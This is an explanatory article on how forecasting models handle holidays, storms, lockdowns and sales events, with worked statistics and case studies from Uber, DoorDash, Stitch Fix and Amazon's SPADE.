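# How deployed models cope with rare events that recur: holidays, cold waves, lockdowns and market crashes

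## Why a model sees too few holidays, storms and crises

A rare recurring extreme is a condition far from normal that people expect to return but that appears only a few times in a model's data. Examples include Thanksgiving, a deep freeze in Texas, a city-wide blackout, a market crash that lasts minutes and, more loosely, a pandemic lockdown. Most of the models are forecasting models, which predict tomorrow's orders, electricity demand or losses from patterns in past records. Companies and public agencies use these forecasts every day to call up drivers, start power stations and set money aside. The records contain a hundred or more similar days for an ordinary Tuesday but only two or three for Thanksgiving.

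Forecasters know more in advance about some rare events than others. They know the date of a holiday but not the size of its effect, such as how far restaurant orders will fall on Christmas evening. Freezes, blackouts and crashes are familiar kinds of event, but forecasters don't know when the next one will come. A pandemic is harder still because the data contain almost no precedent. Influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 made another one conceivable in early 2020, but no supermarket's sales database included a lockdown.

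Computer scientists who study changing data streams classify the changes by their shape instead. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists pandemic shopping and unforeseen weather under sudden drift, an abrupt switch to a new pattern, and uses recurrent drift for an old pattern that reappears. The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the yearly jump in fraud around Black Friday as its example of recurring drift. A freeze fits both categories because it can arrive abruptly and has happened before. For operators, it is more useful to classify events by whether their dates are known in advance, because they can schedule a correction for Thanksgiving but not for a blackout.

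### Changed inputs and changed relations

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. A model uses inputs x, such as the weekday, the temperature and last week's sales, to predict an outcome y. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual forms of shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of outcomes for given inputs, P(y | x), stays the same. The paper's example is a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Snow changes how the pictures look, but not what counts as a car. In real concept drift, P(y | x) changes, for example when a patient becomes resistant to a drug and the same dose has less effect.

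The right fix depends on the type of shift. After a covariate shift, the old examples are still correct, and the fix is to add more from the unfamiliar region. Real concept drift makes some of the old examples wrong, so keeping them worsens the model's predictions.

Whether a holiday changes a model's inputs or the relation between inputs and outcome depends partly on which columns the team collected. A model whose only inputs are the weekday and recent sales treats Thanksgiving like any other Thursday in November, so if sales halve that day, the relation has changed. If a column marks Thanksgiving, the same day is an unusual input with its own fairly stable outcome, and the relation has not changed. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally that shifts usually come from a variable U outside the model's inputs that drives the inputs x, the outcome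 y or both. When U drives both, the inputs and the relation can shift together, even though the pattern of x and y for any given value of U stays fixed.

A severe storm can change both a model's inputs and how they relate to demand. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, describe how Winter Storm Uri in February 2021 brought Texas record heating demand, then frozen generators, then sensor outages. The temperatures were unusual inputs, and because sensors were faulty, their readings no longer related to demand in the usual way.

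For holidays, at least, the missing column is easy to add, but more examples are hard to supply. Over three years of daily data, a column marking Thanksgiving has three ones and 1,092 zeros.

### Three Thanksgivings in 1,095 days

Those three ones are about 0.27% of the examples. Training adjusts a model to make its total error on past examples as small as possible, and ordinary days account for nearly all of that total. *Modeling Holiday Effect on Retail Demand Forecasting* (Xu, 2026), a review of work on retail and energy demand, gives this imbalance as one reason a single model for the whole year can do badly on holidays.

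The usual score, the average of daily errors over a year, is just as insensitive to rare events. *How DoorDash Improves Holiday Predictions via Cascade ML Approach* (Akkoyun and Danish, 2023) reported cutting the delivery company's Christmas error from roughly 60% to roughly 20%. A cut of that size on one day lowers the yearly average by only 40/365, or 0.11 percentage points. A model that averaged 10% would then average 9.89%, and anyone comparing the two versions on that figure would judge them about equal.

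Rare days can still affect training noticeably, because many models minimise squared errors, so a miss of 60% counts 36 times as much as a miss of 10%. On those figures, the three Thanksgivings make up about 9% of the total that training tries to reduce. Xu even warns that a few enormous days can pull the model away from the ordinary ones. Training can therefore take account of the holidays, but it has only three numbers to learn from, and a model flexible enough to match them will also match their random quirks.

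Designers therefore limit how far a few examples can move a model's estimate. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) describes how Prophet, an open-source forecasting tool from Meta, does this. Prophet assumes that each holiday's effect comes from a bell curve centered on zero, so only strong data move the estimate far from zero. If that curve is as wide as the year-to-year spread of the effect, the average of three past examples gets three quarters of the weight and zero gets the rest. An observed fall of 40% then enters the forecast as 30%. This reduces the influence of flukes, but it also makes the model understate a holiday whose effect is real.

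How little three numbers can settle is a matter of textbook statistics. The event effect is the change in the outcome that the event caused, measured against what an ordinary day would have brought. Say the last three Thanksgivings cut orders by 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between years. The 95% interval for the true average effect is

4.30 × 10 / √3 ≈ 25 points

on either side, so the true figure could be a fall of 15% or of 65%. The multiplier 4.30 comes from Student's t distribution. It would be 1.96 if the forecaster knew the spread for certain, but the spread, too, is an estimate from the same three years. For the next single Thanksgiving, which will have its own luck, the interval widens to about 50 points on either side.

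Three years of data often contain fewer than three comparable examples of a holiday, because its effect can depend on the day of the week. Xu cites an analysis of German electricity demand in which fixed-date holidays had a clear effect on most weekdays but no distinct effect on Sundays. Christmas fell on a Monday in 2023, a Wednesday in 2024 and a Thursday in 2025, so data from those years include no example of the Friday Christmas due in 2026. The last one was in 2020, during the pandemic.

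Sometimes the data contain only one past example of an event. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an AI agent corrected a demand forecast for the New Year holiday of 2026. The agent found that demand had been 807.6 on 1 January 2025 and 1,336.5 the next day, and used the ratio to multiply the new forecast by 0.60 for both 1 and 2 January. This was a sensible guess, but a single example doesn't show how much the holiday effect varies, so it can't provide an uncertainty interval. The agent also had no direct precedent for the second day, because 2 January had been a normal working day in 2025.

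The natural remedy is to pool data, estimating an event's effect from many places, products or series at once because each alone has too few examples. A thousand cities with three Thanksgivings each provide 3,000 observations, but all from the same three years. If half of the year-to-year variance is common to every city, pooling narrows the interval for the average effect from 25 points to about 18, no matter how many more cities the company adds.

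### Passing the test three times

A team might reply that it doesn't need a precise estimate, since its system has come through the last three events without trouble. Medical researchers know this problem from small safety trials. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive what a clean record can exclude. If each event carries the same independent probability p of failure, the chance of n clean passes is (1 − p) to the power n. Set that equal to 0.05 and solve, and the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is

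1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3 this gives 63%. A system that fails at more than half of all such events could easily have passed three in a row. Bringing the limit below 5% takes 59 events without a failure, which for a yearly holiday means 59 years. The 63% is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Engineers usually have other grounds for confidence, such as simulations or knowledge of the mechanism, and they must rely mainly on those.

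Many extreme events do not happen every year. Hydrologists describe their rarity with the return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. *100 year flood*, a guide from the US Geological Survey (USGS), converts return periods into yearly odds. A 50-year event has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a 100-year flood has a 1% chance. The odds do not drop after an event, so two 100-year floods can happen in consecutive years. A three-year record has a 94% chance of containing no 50-year event (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). USGS asks for at least ten years of data to estimate return periods and prefers thirty, but few companies have thirty years of comparable data.

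The table extends the same sums to longer records of a yearly event whose measured effects have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Years of data | 95% interval, average effect | 95% interval, next event | Highest failure rate still possible after a clean record | Chance that a 50-year event is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±90 points | ±156 points | 78% | 96% |
| 3 | ±25 | ±50 | 63% | 94% |
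| 5 | ±12 | ±30 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | ±7 | ±24 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | ±4 | ±21 | 10% | 55% |

The estimates improve most when the record grows from two years of data to five. The failure rate falls much more slowly. Even after thirty years, the next event remains uncertain by about 20 points, because that part of the uncertainty is inherent in the event.

### How forecasters keep score

Forecasters measure a model's accuracy with a backtest, which compares its predictions with past outcomes that were not in its training data. Those outcomes should come after the training period, because a model trained on data from December will appear better at predicting November than it really is. In *ReasonCast*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained demand models for the Chinese retailer Alibaba on data from August 2024 to August 2025, used the next two months to choose between versions, and tested on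 fifteen separate weeks between November 2025 and May 2026. For each week, the models received only data available before it began. Ten of the fifteen weeks were holiday weeks and three were sales events, a far larger share than in an ordinary year.

Their main score is the weighted mean absolute percentage error, or wMAPE: total absolute error divided by total actual volume. With y for each actual value and ŷ for its forecast,

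wMAPE = Σ|y − ŷ| / Σ|y|.

wMAPE adds up the errors before dividing by total volume, so busy days count for more than quiet ones. If the day has half the normal volume, as a holiday might for a delivery service, the same cut in its error from 60% to 20% improves the yearly wMAPE by only 0.05 points. If it is a sales event with five times the normal volume, the improvement is 0.54 points. Neither figure is a good measure of the money at stake. Xu reports that Black Friday, Cyber Monday and the Christmas season can bring in 30% to 50% of a year's revenue in categories such as consumer electronics and gifts.

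The newest forecasting models learn from huge collections of unrelated series, but *xTime* (2025) argues that even these models are trained on too few extremes, because normal patterns dominate the collections as well. The measurements by Yang and colleagues are consistent with this. Without further training, a small version of Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model from Amazon, had a wMAPE of 7.91% in stable weeks and 31.28% on holidays. In a year with 30 such holidays of average volume, its overall wMAPE would still be just under 10%.

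A single number is also the wrong thing to forecast when one direction of error costs more than the other. A grid operator wants enough power for nearly every evening, not for half of them. A quantile forecast gives the level that the outcome will stay below with a stated probability τ, such as 90%. Its score, the quantile loss, charges different prices for the two directions. For an outcome y and a forecast q,

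loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

With τ at 0.9, a forecast that is 100 units too low adds 90 to the loss, and one that is 100 units too high adds 10. Over many days, the total loss is lowest when the forecast is the level that outcomes exceed one day in ten.

This works well for moderate levels but breaks down in the tail, the outcomes so large or small that they seldom occur. *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (2022) places the breakdown at the level that fewer than one outcome in the sample is expected to exceed. For 1,095 days, that is a τ of about 99.9%, a level exceeded about once in three years. Beyond it the formula has no data to fit, so forecasters must extrapolate, for instance with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest observations.

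Averages can also hide failures in situations that are common in the data. Benchmarks usually reduce the quantile loss to one number per model, as the tables in *Chronos-2* (2026) do. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results of such a benchmark. On San Francisco Bay Area motorways, three pretrained models missed the true speed by about 3 mph on average, but by 11 mph when traffic was passing between free flow and congestion. In those periods, one model's 90% intervals contained the true speed only 55% of the time. Speed would either stay near 65 mph or drop to 15, but the models put their intervals in between. These transitions happen daily on busy roads, so rarity cannot explain the errors, and averaging hides even more when events are rare.

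The simplest remedy is to score the difficult periods separately. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) does this for electricity, with one set of errors for high-demand periods and another for the rest, and uses both to choose among eleven quantile levels from 50% to 99%. Zhao and colleagues go further, arguing that a storm's structure matters as well as its rarity, and that testers should build named scenarios of adjustable severity and report the error for each. This would make up for the shortage of examples, but only for events that testers thought to include. A tester in 2019 would probably have included a cold wave, but would have been much less likely to include a lockdown.

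Working systems have since encountered all of these conditions. Uber and DoorDash forecast orders on public holidays, and Amazon and Alibaba forecast sales events. Electricity forecasters faced severe cold in December 2022 and again in January 2026. The first COVID-19 lockdowns disrupted grocery, hospital and electricity models within weeks of each other. Flash crashes have tested trading algorithms, financial crises have tested banks' risk models, and the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 tested robotaxis. Researchers deliberately removed extremes from the training data of weather and flood models to see how the models would behave without them.

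## Holiday orders at Uber and DoorDash

New Year's Eve is one of Uber's busiest dates of the year, but in 2017 its forecasters had data from only a handful of them. Even those few might not be comparable, because the riders could be different people each year. Smyl, Shanmugam and Laptev (2017), in *Engineering Extreme Event Forecasting at Uber with Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe how the company compensated for the short history by training a single neural network on trip records from many cities.

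### One network for many cities

The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a series one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. For each city, the team supplied past trips, forecasts of rain, wind and temperature, the numbers of trips in progress and registered users, and local holidays and events. They took logarithms, rescaled the values and removed the trend, which made large and small cities more comparable. They then cut each city's record into overlapping windows, each pairing a run of days with the days that followed, and trained one network on the windows from all cities.

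The first version, a plain LSTM, did no better than Uber's existing model, which made a classical statistical forecast for each series and then used machine learning to predict the remaining error. The LSTM failed because it couldn't distinguish one city's series from another's, so the team added a second network that compresses a city's recent history into a short list of numbers. They gave this list to the forecasting network along with the new inputs.

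The addition reduced the error by 14% compared with the plain LSTM and by more than 25% compared with the classical model in Uber's monitoring tool. The error measure was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), which divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value. *Time-Series Modeling with Neural Networks at Uber* (Laptev, 2017) gives the results for individual holidays.

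| Holiday | Previous model, SMAPE | Pooled network, SMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Christmas Day | 29.2% | 11.1% |
| Martin Luther King Jr. Day | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Independence Day | 17.6% | 2.8% |
| Veterans Day | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| New Year's Day | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| Labor Day | 6.9% | 2.9% |

Forecasts improved most for Christmas and hardly at all for New Year's Day. Smyl and colleagues summarise the gain over the previous model as 2% to 18%, which seems to mean percentage points, since the differences in the table run from 1 to 18. But the evidence is limited, because Laptev lists only three years of data from ten cities, or 30 examples of each holiday, including any held out for testing. A test on the final year would cover a single Christmas across the ten cities.

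Pooling gives the network more examples of each holiday. Because the cities share the network's weights, a fall in trips at Christmas in one city changes the forecasts for all the others, including a new city with no Christmas on record. This works only if cities with similar inputs and fingerprints respond to a holiday in similar ways. If a resort fills up at Christmas and a business district empties, but their ordinary weeks look alike, the network will predict something in between for both. Laptev's slides list differences in holiday behavior between cities as one of the difficulties. Smyl and colleagues advise using such a network when there are many long, correlated series.

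More recent evidence suggests that pooling can help even when places differ a good deal. *RideBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same ten areas while raising the number of areas in the training data from 10 to 200. The data were synthesized from the records of the ride-hailing company DiDi. Forecasts for the ten areas kept improving as the training data grew, although holidays raise demand by very different amounts from one area to another and lower it in some. The comparison covered week-ahead forecasts in general, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was on holidays.

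Uber also used its forecasts to raise alarms when trip counts looked wrong, and there the 2017 network had a serious gap. It gave a single number with no range around it. According to Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, this caused many false alarms on holidays, when forecasts were least certain. Their remedy was to run the trained network many times while switching off a random selection of its units each time. The spread of the answers, η₁, estimates how unsure the network is about an input. They combined it with η₂, the typical error on separate validation data:

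η = √(η₁² + η₂²)

An alarm goes off only when the actual count falls outside the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 × η on either side of the forecast. If η₂ is 4% and η₁ is 3% on an ordinary day, the interval is about 10% either way. If η₁ rises to 12% at Christmas, the interval widens to about 25% either way. Since η₂ is a single average over the whole validation set, it is the same at Christmas as on any other day. Only η₁ can widen the interval for a holiday, and the random switching may not raise it enough.

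### Why a decision tree averages its holidays

At DoorDash, the trouble came from pooling different holidays. The company forecasts orders and available drivers for thousands of small groups of ZIP codes, and uses the forecasts to recruit drivers and to add pay where it expects too few. Akkoyun and Danish explain that its main model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts past days by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a day is a Saturday, until each day lands in a final group, called a leaf. The tree then forecasts a new day by averaging the past days in the same leaf.

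The designers limit how finely a tree can divide the data, because a leaf with only two or three days would reproduce the quirks of those days. If each leaf must hold at least five days, for example, three past Thanksgivings cannot form their own leaf, even if a column in the data marks them. The tree can still separate holidays from ordinary days, since that removes a lot of error, so Thanksgiving is grouped with other holidays.

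In Akkoyun and Danish's example, orders fall by 50% on Thanksgiving and by 25% on the Fourth of July, and the leaf that contains both, along with Christmas, has an average of −35%. An area with 100 orders on an ordinary day gets a forecast of 65 for every holiday. On Thanksgiving 50 orders come in, so the forecast is 15 too high, and DoorDash may pay for drivers it doesn't need. On the Fourth of July 75 come in, so the forecast is 10 too low, and customers may wait. (Akkoyun and Danish label the two errors the other way round, which contradicts their figures.) Later trees in a boosted model can correct part of the error, but they have the same limits.

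### Taking the holiday out and putting it back

DoorDash keeps holidays in its data but corrects their values, in what it calls a cascade. It rejected using separate models for holidays and ordinary days because its forecasts depend heavily on the most recent orders. A model without holidays in its data would have a gap in those orders when it had to forecast the week after Christmas.

The cascade begins with a separate linear regression for each combination of area and time of day. Each regression has a column for every holiday, and its coefficients are used to calculate a multiplier that converts the holiday's order volume to that of an ordinary day. DoorDash runs thousands of these small regressions in parallel and stores the multipliers in a table.

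The next step cleans the series. Suppose an area had 100 orders on Thanksgiving 2022 and its multiplier is 1.5. The system replaces the 100 with 150, its estimate of what an ordinary Thursday would have brought, and trains the tree model on the cleaned record. For the coming Thanksgiving the tree model produces an ordinary-day forecast, and the system divides it by the multiplier:

100 × 1.5 = 150, then 150 / 1.5 = 100

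If the business grows and the ordinary-day forecast rises to 180, the holiday forecast becomes 120. The tree model accounts for growth and the weekly pattern, so the multiplier only has to account for the holiday. Akkoyun and Danish describe a multiplier of 1.5 as a 50% decline in orders, but a drop from 150 to 100 is a decline of one third, and a 50% decline would need a multiplier of 2.

The cascade cut the Christmas wMAPE from 60–70% to 10–20%, and Thanksgiving improved by a similar amount. It was also more accurate in the days after a holiday, when the old model carried the holiday's extreme values into its forecasts. The average improvement across all holidays in a year was 10 percentage points, so most holidays improved far less than those two. If the company counted ten holidays, for example, improvements of about 50 points on Christmas and Thanksgiving would account for the entire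 average.

This approach gave DoorDash extra steps to build and maintain, but the multipliers also helped the team explain the forecasts to colleagues in other departments, who trusted the system more as a result.

The regression is the weak point, because each group of ZIP codes at one time of day has few orders and only one Thanksgiving a year. If a group normally places 25 lunch orders, chance alone moves the count by about 5, or 20%. Dividing DoorDash's data this finely allows a separate Thanksgiving estimate for each area, but it gives up the extra examples that Uber gained by pooling.

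### An experiment that would have taken a year

More accurate forecasts could make DoorDash's deliveries slower. The company's pay system might add money as a hedge wherever forecasts are unreliable, and better forecasts could lead it to withdraw that money, leaving fewer drivers on the road. DoorDash therefore wanted to run an experiment before adopting the cascade.

Its usual experiment is a switchback, which assigns each combination of area and time slot to either the old or the new system. This would have given misleading results here because drivers can change when and where they work. If the new forecasts led to extra pay in the evening, drivers might skip the afternoon. If they led to extra pay in one neighborhood, drivers might come over from the next, and the experiment itself would make the comparison area worse.

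The only way around this was to give whole markets one system or the other. Markets and holidays are both few, so Akkoyun and Danish estimated that they would need at least a year to collect enough data, and the company wasn't willing to wait that long.

They settled for checking that the new system did no harm. They compared markets on Super Bowl day, Valentine's Day and Presidents' Day and found no deterioration. They estimated the benefit from backtests, in which the cascade cut the order volume lost to poor service over Thanksgiving and Christmas by about 25%. The two results gave managers a worst case and a best case, which were enough to win approval.

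The evidence for the worst case is weaker than it appears, because an experiment too small to detect a benefit is also too small to detect a harm of the same size. If Presidents' Day hardly changes the number of orders, its multiplier is close to 1 and the two systems make nearly the same forecast, so a test on that day reveals little about the new one. The backtests did cover the big holidays, but past data cannot show how drivers would have reacted to pay that DoorDash never offered them. The company probably made the right decision, given how bad the old Christmas forecasts were, but it had not directly measured the new system's effect on the big holidays.

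### Shrinking a noisy estimate

There is a middle way between one estimate for all areas and a separate estimate for each. Shrinkage pulls every separate estimate toward a common value, and pulls harder when the evidence behind it is weak. Say Thanksgiving orders fall by 40% across all areas on average, the true effects differ between areas with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each area's result varies by 10 points from year to year. With three years of data, the weight on an area's own average is

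5² / (5² + 10²/3) = 0.43.

An area with a recorded fall of 60% then gets an estimate of about 49%. With ten years of data, the weight rises to 0.71 and the estimate to 54%. An area with no history gets the common 40%.

The common value can also be zero, as in Prophet, but Prophet's bell curve reduces large, well-supported effects by the same proportion as small doubtful ones. The clothing company Stitch Fix used a more selective version. Marthaler, in *Tis the Season...to be Bayesian!*, describes the effect of each holiday on a date t with a flexible curve:

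h(t) = 2λ × exp(−|z|^ω) / (1 + exp(−κz)), where z = (t − μ) / σ

The parameter μ shifts the center of the effect away from the official date, σ sets how many days the effect lasts, ω sets how pointed it is, and κ sets how lopsided it is. The curve can therefore follow patterns such as Google searches for "Santa Claus", which climb for about a week and collapse after Christmas Eve. The model shrinks λ, the height at the center.

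The model uses a horseshoe prior, which assumes that most holidays have no effect and a few have a large one. Each holiday's effect, λ, is drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, whose width is the product of two scales. One scale is shared by all holidays and kept small, which pulls every effect toward zero. The other is specific to each holiday and can become very large, so an effect with strong evidence behind it is hardly reduced. The user sets the strength of the pull by estimating how many holidays are likely to matter. The formula divides that number by the number of remaining holidays, so 3 out of 13 gives 3 / (13 − 3) = 0.3. Marthaler reports that without such a prior, the model fits noise by assigning an effect to every holiday.

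He trained the model on four years of Google search counts and tested it on a fifth year. The forecast for "fireworks" followed the actual searches closely, but the model attributed some of them to the wrong holidays. It attributed the peak for Guy Fawkes Day, 5 November, to Halloween, because Guy Fawkes Day was missing from its American calendar. It also attributed part of the rise before the Fourth of July to Father's Day. This kind of error can go unnoticed for a while because the two dates are always close together. But Father's Day moves between 15 and 21 June, and the misattributed searches in the forecast move with it.

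### Pretrained models on holidays

Pretrained forecasting models such as Chronos-2 take pooling furthest. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, using nine hourly series that included Madrid traffic, New York subway and bus trips, German electricity demand and water use in Alicante. They scored holidays separately with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the model's error by the usual error of repeating last week's values. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means the two errors are equal.

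| Model | Ordinary days, no calendar | Holidays, no calendar | Holidays, yes-or-no column | Holidays, treated as Sundays | Holidays, separate profile per weekday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.64 | 2.23 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 0.77 | 2.82 | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.67 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.74 | 2.16 | 2.22 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.60 | 2.12 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Without calendar information, all four pretrained models did about three to four times worse on holidays than on ordinary days. Kreusel and colleagues also tested a much simpler forecast, which was the average of each series by hour and weekday, with holidays counted as Sundays. It scored 1.54 on holidays, better than any of the pretrained models without a calendar, but it was much worse than all of them on ordinary days.

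Adding calendar information as an input improved the models, though the effect depended on its form. A plain column marking holidays, alongside columns for the hour and weekday, helped three models and slightly hurt TiRex-2. Supplying the average past value for that hour on Sundays and holidays worked better. This average gives the model a realistic level for the forecast as well as marking the day as unusual. Even then, errors on holidays stayed well above those on ordinary days.

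The last column of the table gives the results of using a separate average for holidays on each day of the week. This is more precise in principle, but each average rests on very few days, and all four models did worse than when holidays shared a profile with Sundays. Retail forecasters face the same trade-off. Xu describes a common scheme that sorts dates into eight types by whether the period before, the period itself and the period after contain a holiday. Looking further ahead and back captures more of the build-up and aftermath, but it creates more types, with fewer examples of each.

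The models in this test also received only the previous 8,192 hours (341 days) of data, so they could not use the previous Christmas when forecasting Christmas Day. They had to rely on other holidays or Sundays. That is reasonable for traffic and electricity, since offices empty on public holidays much as they do on Sundays, but there is less reason to expect it to work for restaurant orders on Thanksgiving.

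A model trained on the company's own data can forecast holidays better than a pretrained model if it also receives the holiday calendar as an input. In the DiDi data, Lin and colleagues found holiday wMAPEs of 15.2% to 15.9% for four pretrained models and 12.8% for TiDE, the best of the models they trained themselves. TiDE was trained on three years of data from 200 areas and received upcoming holidays as inputs. Models trained on the same data without those inputs mostly scored around 15%, about the same as the pretrained models, so most of TiDE's advantage seems to come from combining local training with the calendar. Chronos-2 can also take holidays as inputs, but it gained less from them than from weather. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the codes for holiday types, because the pretrained model never learned what they mean in this data.

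Adding the calendar can also increase errors on ordinary days. In *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*, Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026) gave TimesFM 3.0 the calendar, opening hours, weather and past consumption for a teaching building in Delft. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, fell from 53.7 to 39.5 kWh on holidays but rose from 23.0 to 26.0 kWh on workdays and from 29.3 to 31.7 kWh on weekends. These figures are rough because only 11 of the 57 test days were holidays. The mean absolute error over all the days barely changed, from 20.01 to 19.97 kWh.

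## Sales events at Amazon and Alibaba

A big sale can distort a forecast for weeks after it ends. Suppose a product normally sells 100 units a day and a two-day sale triples that to 300. Exponential smoothing, a simple forecasting method, moves its estimate of the normal level part of the way toward each new day's sales. If it moves 20% of the way, the estimate rises to 140 after the first day of the sale and 172 after the second. Sales then drop immediately back to 100, but the forecast comes down slowly.

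| Day | Sales | Forecast made the evening before |
|---|---|---|
| First day of the sale | 300 | 100 |
| Second day of the sale | 300 | 140 |
| 1 day after | 100 | 172 |
| 2 days after | 100 | 158 |
| 7 days after | 100 | 119 |
| 14 days after | 100 | 104 |

This is carry-over, the error a model makes after an event when it treats the event's values as normal. It leaves more unsold stock when a retailer orders ahead. Exponential smoothing predicts the same level for every future day, so a retailer that orders two weeks of stock on the last evening of the sale buys 14 × 172 = 2,408 units but sells only 1,400.

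After a sale, daily sales often fall below 100 because customers have stocked up. If they fell to 80 on the first day, the forecast would be 92 units too high instead of 72. *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (Abolghasemi, Eshragh and colleagues, 2019) describes this dip and notes that staff commonly adjust promotional forecasts by hand.

Deleting the sale days from the record would prevent carry-over, but it would also remove the only examples of a sale. Marketing researchers have long dealt with this by splitting demand into a smooth baseline and a promotional uplift, as *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing* (2026) recounts. DoorDash's holiday multipliers are a version of the same idea, and Amazon built the split into a neural network.

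### Amazon's two partial forecasts

In 2008 Amazon used textbook forecasting methods. According to Amazon Science, the company's research site, its teams then added one component for seasonal products such as winter jackets and another for spikes caused by price changes, until the system became very hard to maintain. They replaced it with neural networks that handle all products together. Two of these are MQCNN, which summarizes a product's history with filters that slide along the series, and the later MQT, which can also give some past dates more weight than others. Both networks receive the dates of promotions and holidays as inputs, but Wolff, Olivares and colleagues (2024) found in *SPADE Split Peak Attention DEcomposition* that both carried event demand over into their forecasts for the following weeks.

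Their replacement, SPADE, starts with a mask made from the event calendar. The mask m is 1 on the dates of promotions and holidays and 0 on all others, in the past and in the future. SPADE uses it first to clean the history. With x for the recorded value on date t,

cleaned x(t) = x(t) if m(t) = 0, and x(s) if m(t) = 1,

where s is the last ordinary date before t. Forecasters call this a forward fill. In the example above, the record 100, 100, 300, 300 becomes 100, 100, 100, 100. The sliding filters see only the cleaned record, and from their summary the network makes a baseline forecast for every future date.

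A separate part of the network forecasts the uplift. It uses attention, a calculation that compares one item with many others and takes a weighted average of them. Here it compares a coming event with past events only, which also saves computation. Each past event j gets a score from the match between two lists of numbers, one describing the coming event and one describing event j. The weights are

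weight(j) = exp(score(j)) / Σ exp(score(k)), with the sum over past events.

If the network puts 80% of the weight on the last Black Friday, which added 200 units, and 20% on a summer sale that added 100, the average is 180. (The real network averages learned numbers and converts the result into units afterwards.) The full forecast for a future date h is the sum of the two parts:

forecast(h) = baseline(h) + m(h) × uplift(h).

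On an ordinary date m is 0, so there is no uplift and the forecast returns to the baseline the day after a sale. The published formulas have no separate term for the dip that follows stockpiling, but the network could learn something about it from the days after earlier sales, which remain in the cleaned history.

### What SPADE improved

Wolff and colleagues trained the models on hundreds of millions of product series from several countries, covering 2019 to 2022, and tested them on 2023. The table gives the quantile loss divided by total demand, scaled so that MQT is always 1.

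| Period | Forecast level | SPADE | MQCNN | MQT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dates | 50% | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1 |
| All dates | 90% | 0.99 | 1.20 | 1 |
| During events | 50% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 |
| During events | 90% | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1 |
| After events, worst-affected products | 50% | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1 |
| After events, worst-affected products | 90% | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1 |

Wolff and colleagues report that SPADE's forecasts were 3.9% better than MQT's during events and 4.5% better after them, and about 30% better for the worst-affected products after promotions and holidays. SPADE's median forecast was less than 1% better than the older MQCNN's during events.

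The two older models were MQCNN and the newer MQT. MQT's overall median error was 16% lower, so anyone choosing by that measure would have switched to it. But its error on the worst-affected products after events was 7% higher, and this is the kind of error that leaves warehouses full.

The 30% figure may be inflated, because Wolff and colleagues don't explain how they picked the worst-affected products. If they picked them by MQT's errors in the test year, the group would include products on which MQT was merely unlucky, and almost any other model would look better on those. The 4.5% figure covers all products, so it doesn't have this problem.

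As with Thanksgiving across cities, pooling many series doesn't add years of data. All the series share the same three or four Black Fridays (Wolff and colleagues mention three years of training data in one place and four in another), and some of those fell during the pandemic. The test year has one more.

To find out which part of SPADE was responsible for its results, the team ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds components one at a time. It used 555 monthly series of Australian tourism from 1998 to 2016. To control the peaks, the team created them by adding random noise to 3% of the data. It trained each version of the network from ten random starting points to forecast the final twelve months.

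For MQT, cleaning the history with a forward fill cut the 90% quantile loss after peaks from 0.0909 to 0.0777, and adding the special attention cut it to 0.0762. The forward fill, which a firm could do in a spreadsheet, therefore accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement. At the median, the total gain was about 10% and the attention contributed more of it, but the 95% intervals of the versions overlap.

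Artificial peaks are a fair test of carry-over, because a peak should not affect the forecasts that follow it, whatever caused it. But they can't properly test whether the attention can forecast the size of an event. Their sizes are random, so the attention can't learn to predict them from earlier peaks, and the median error during peaks fell by only 0.2%. The only evidence on whether the attention can forecast an event's size comes from Amazon's private data.

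Wolff and colleagues describe SPADE as a production model. *SPADE-S*, a follow-up by an overlapping team (Wolff, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), adds that SPADE enabled Amazon to forecast demand worldwide with a single model and retire others. It also reports that SPADE was weak on slow-selling products. The quantile loss is measured in units, so a 10% miss on a product that sells 10,000 units counts a thousand times as much as a 10% miss on one that sells ten. SPADE's overall scores would have given little sign of this weakness. In one Amazon dataset of about 700 million series, 64% had no sales in the previous year. SPADE-S sends such products, unless they are new, to a small separate network, which cut their 90% quantile loss by 10% in that dataset.

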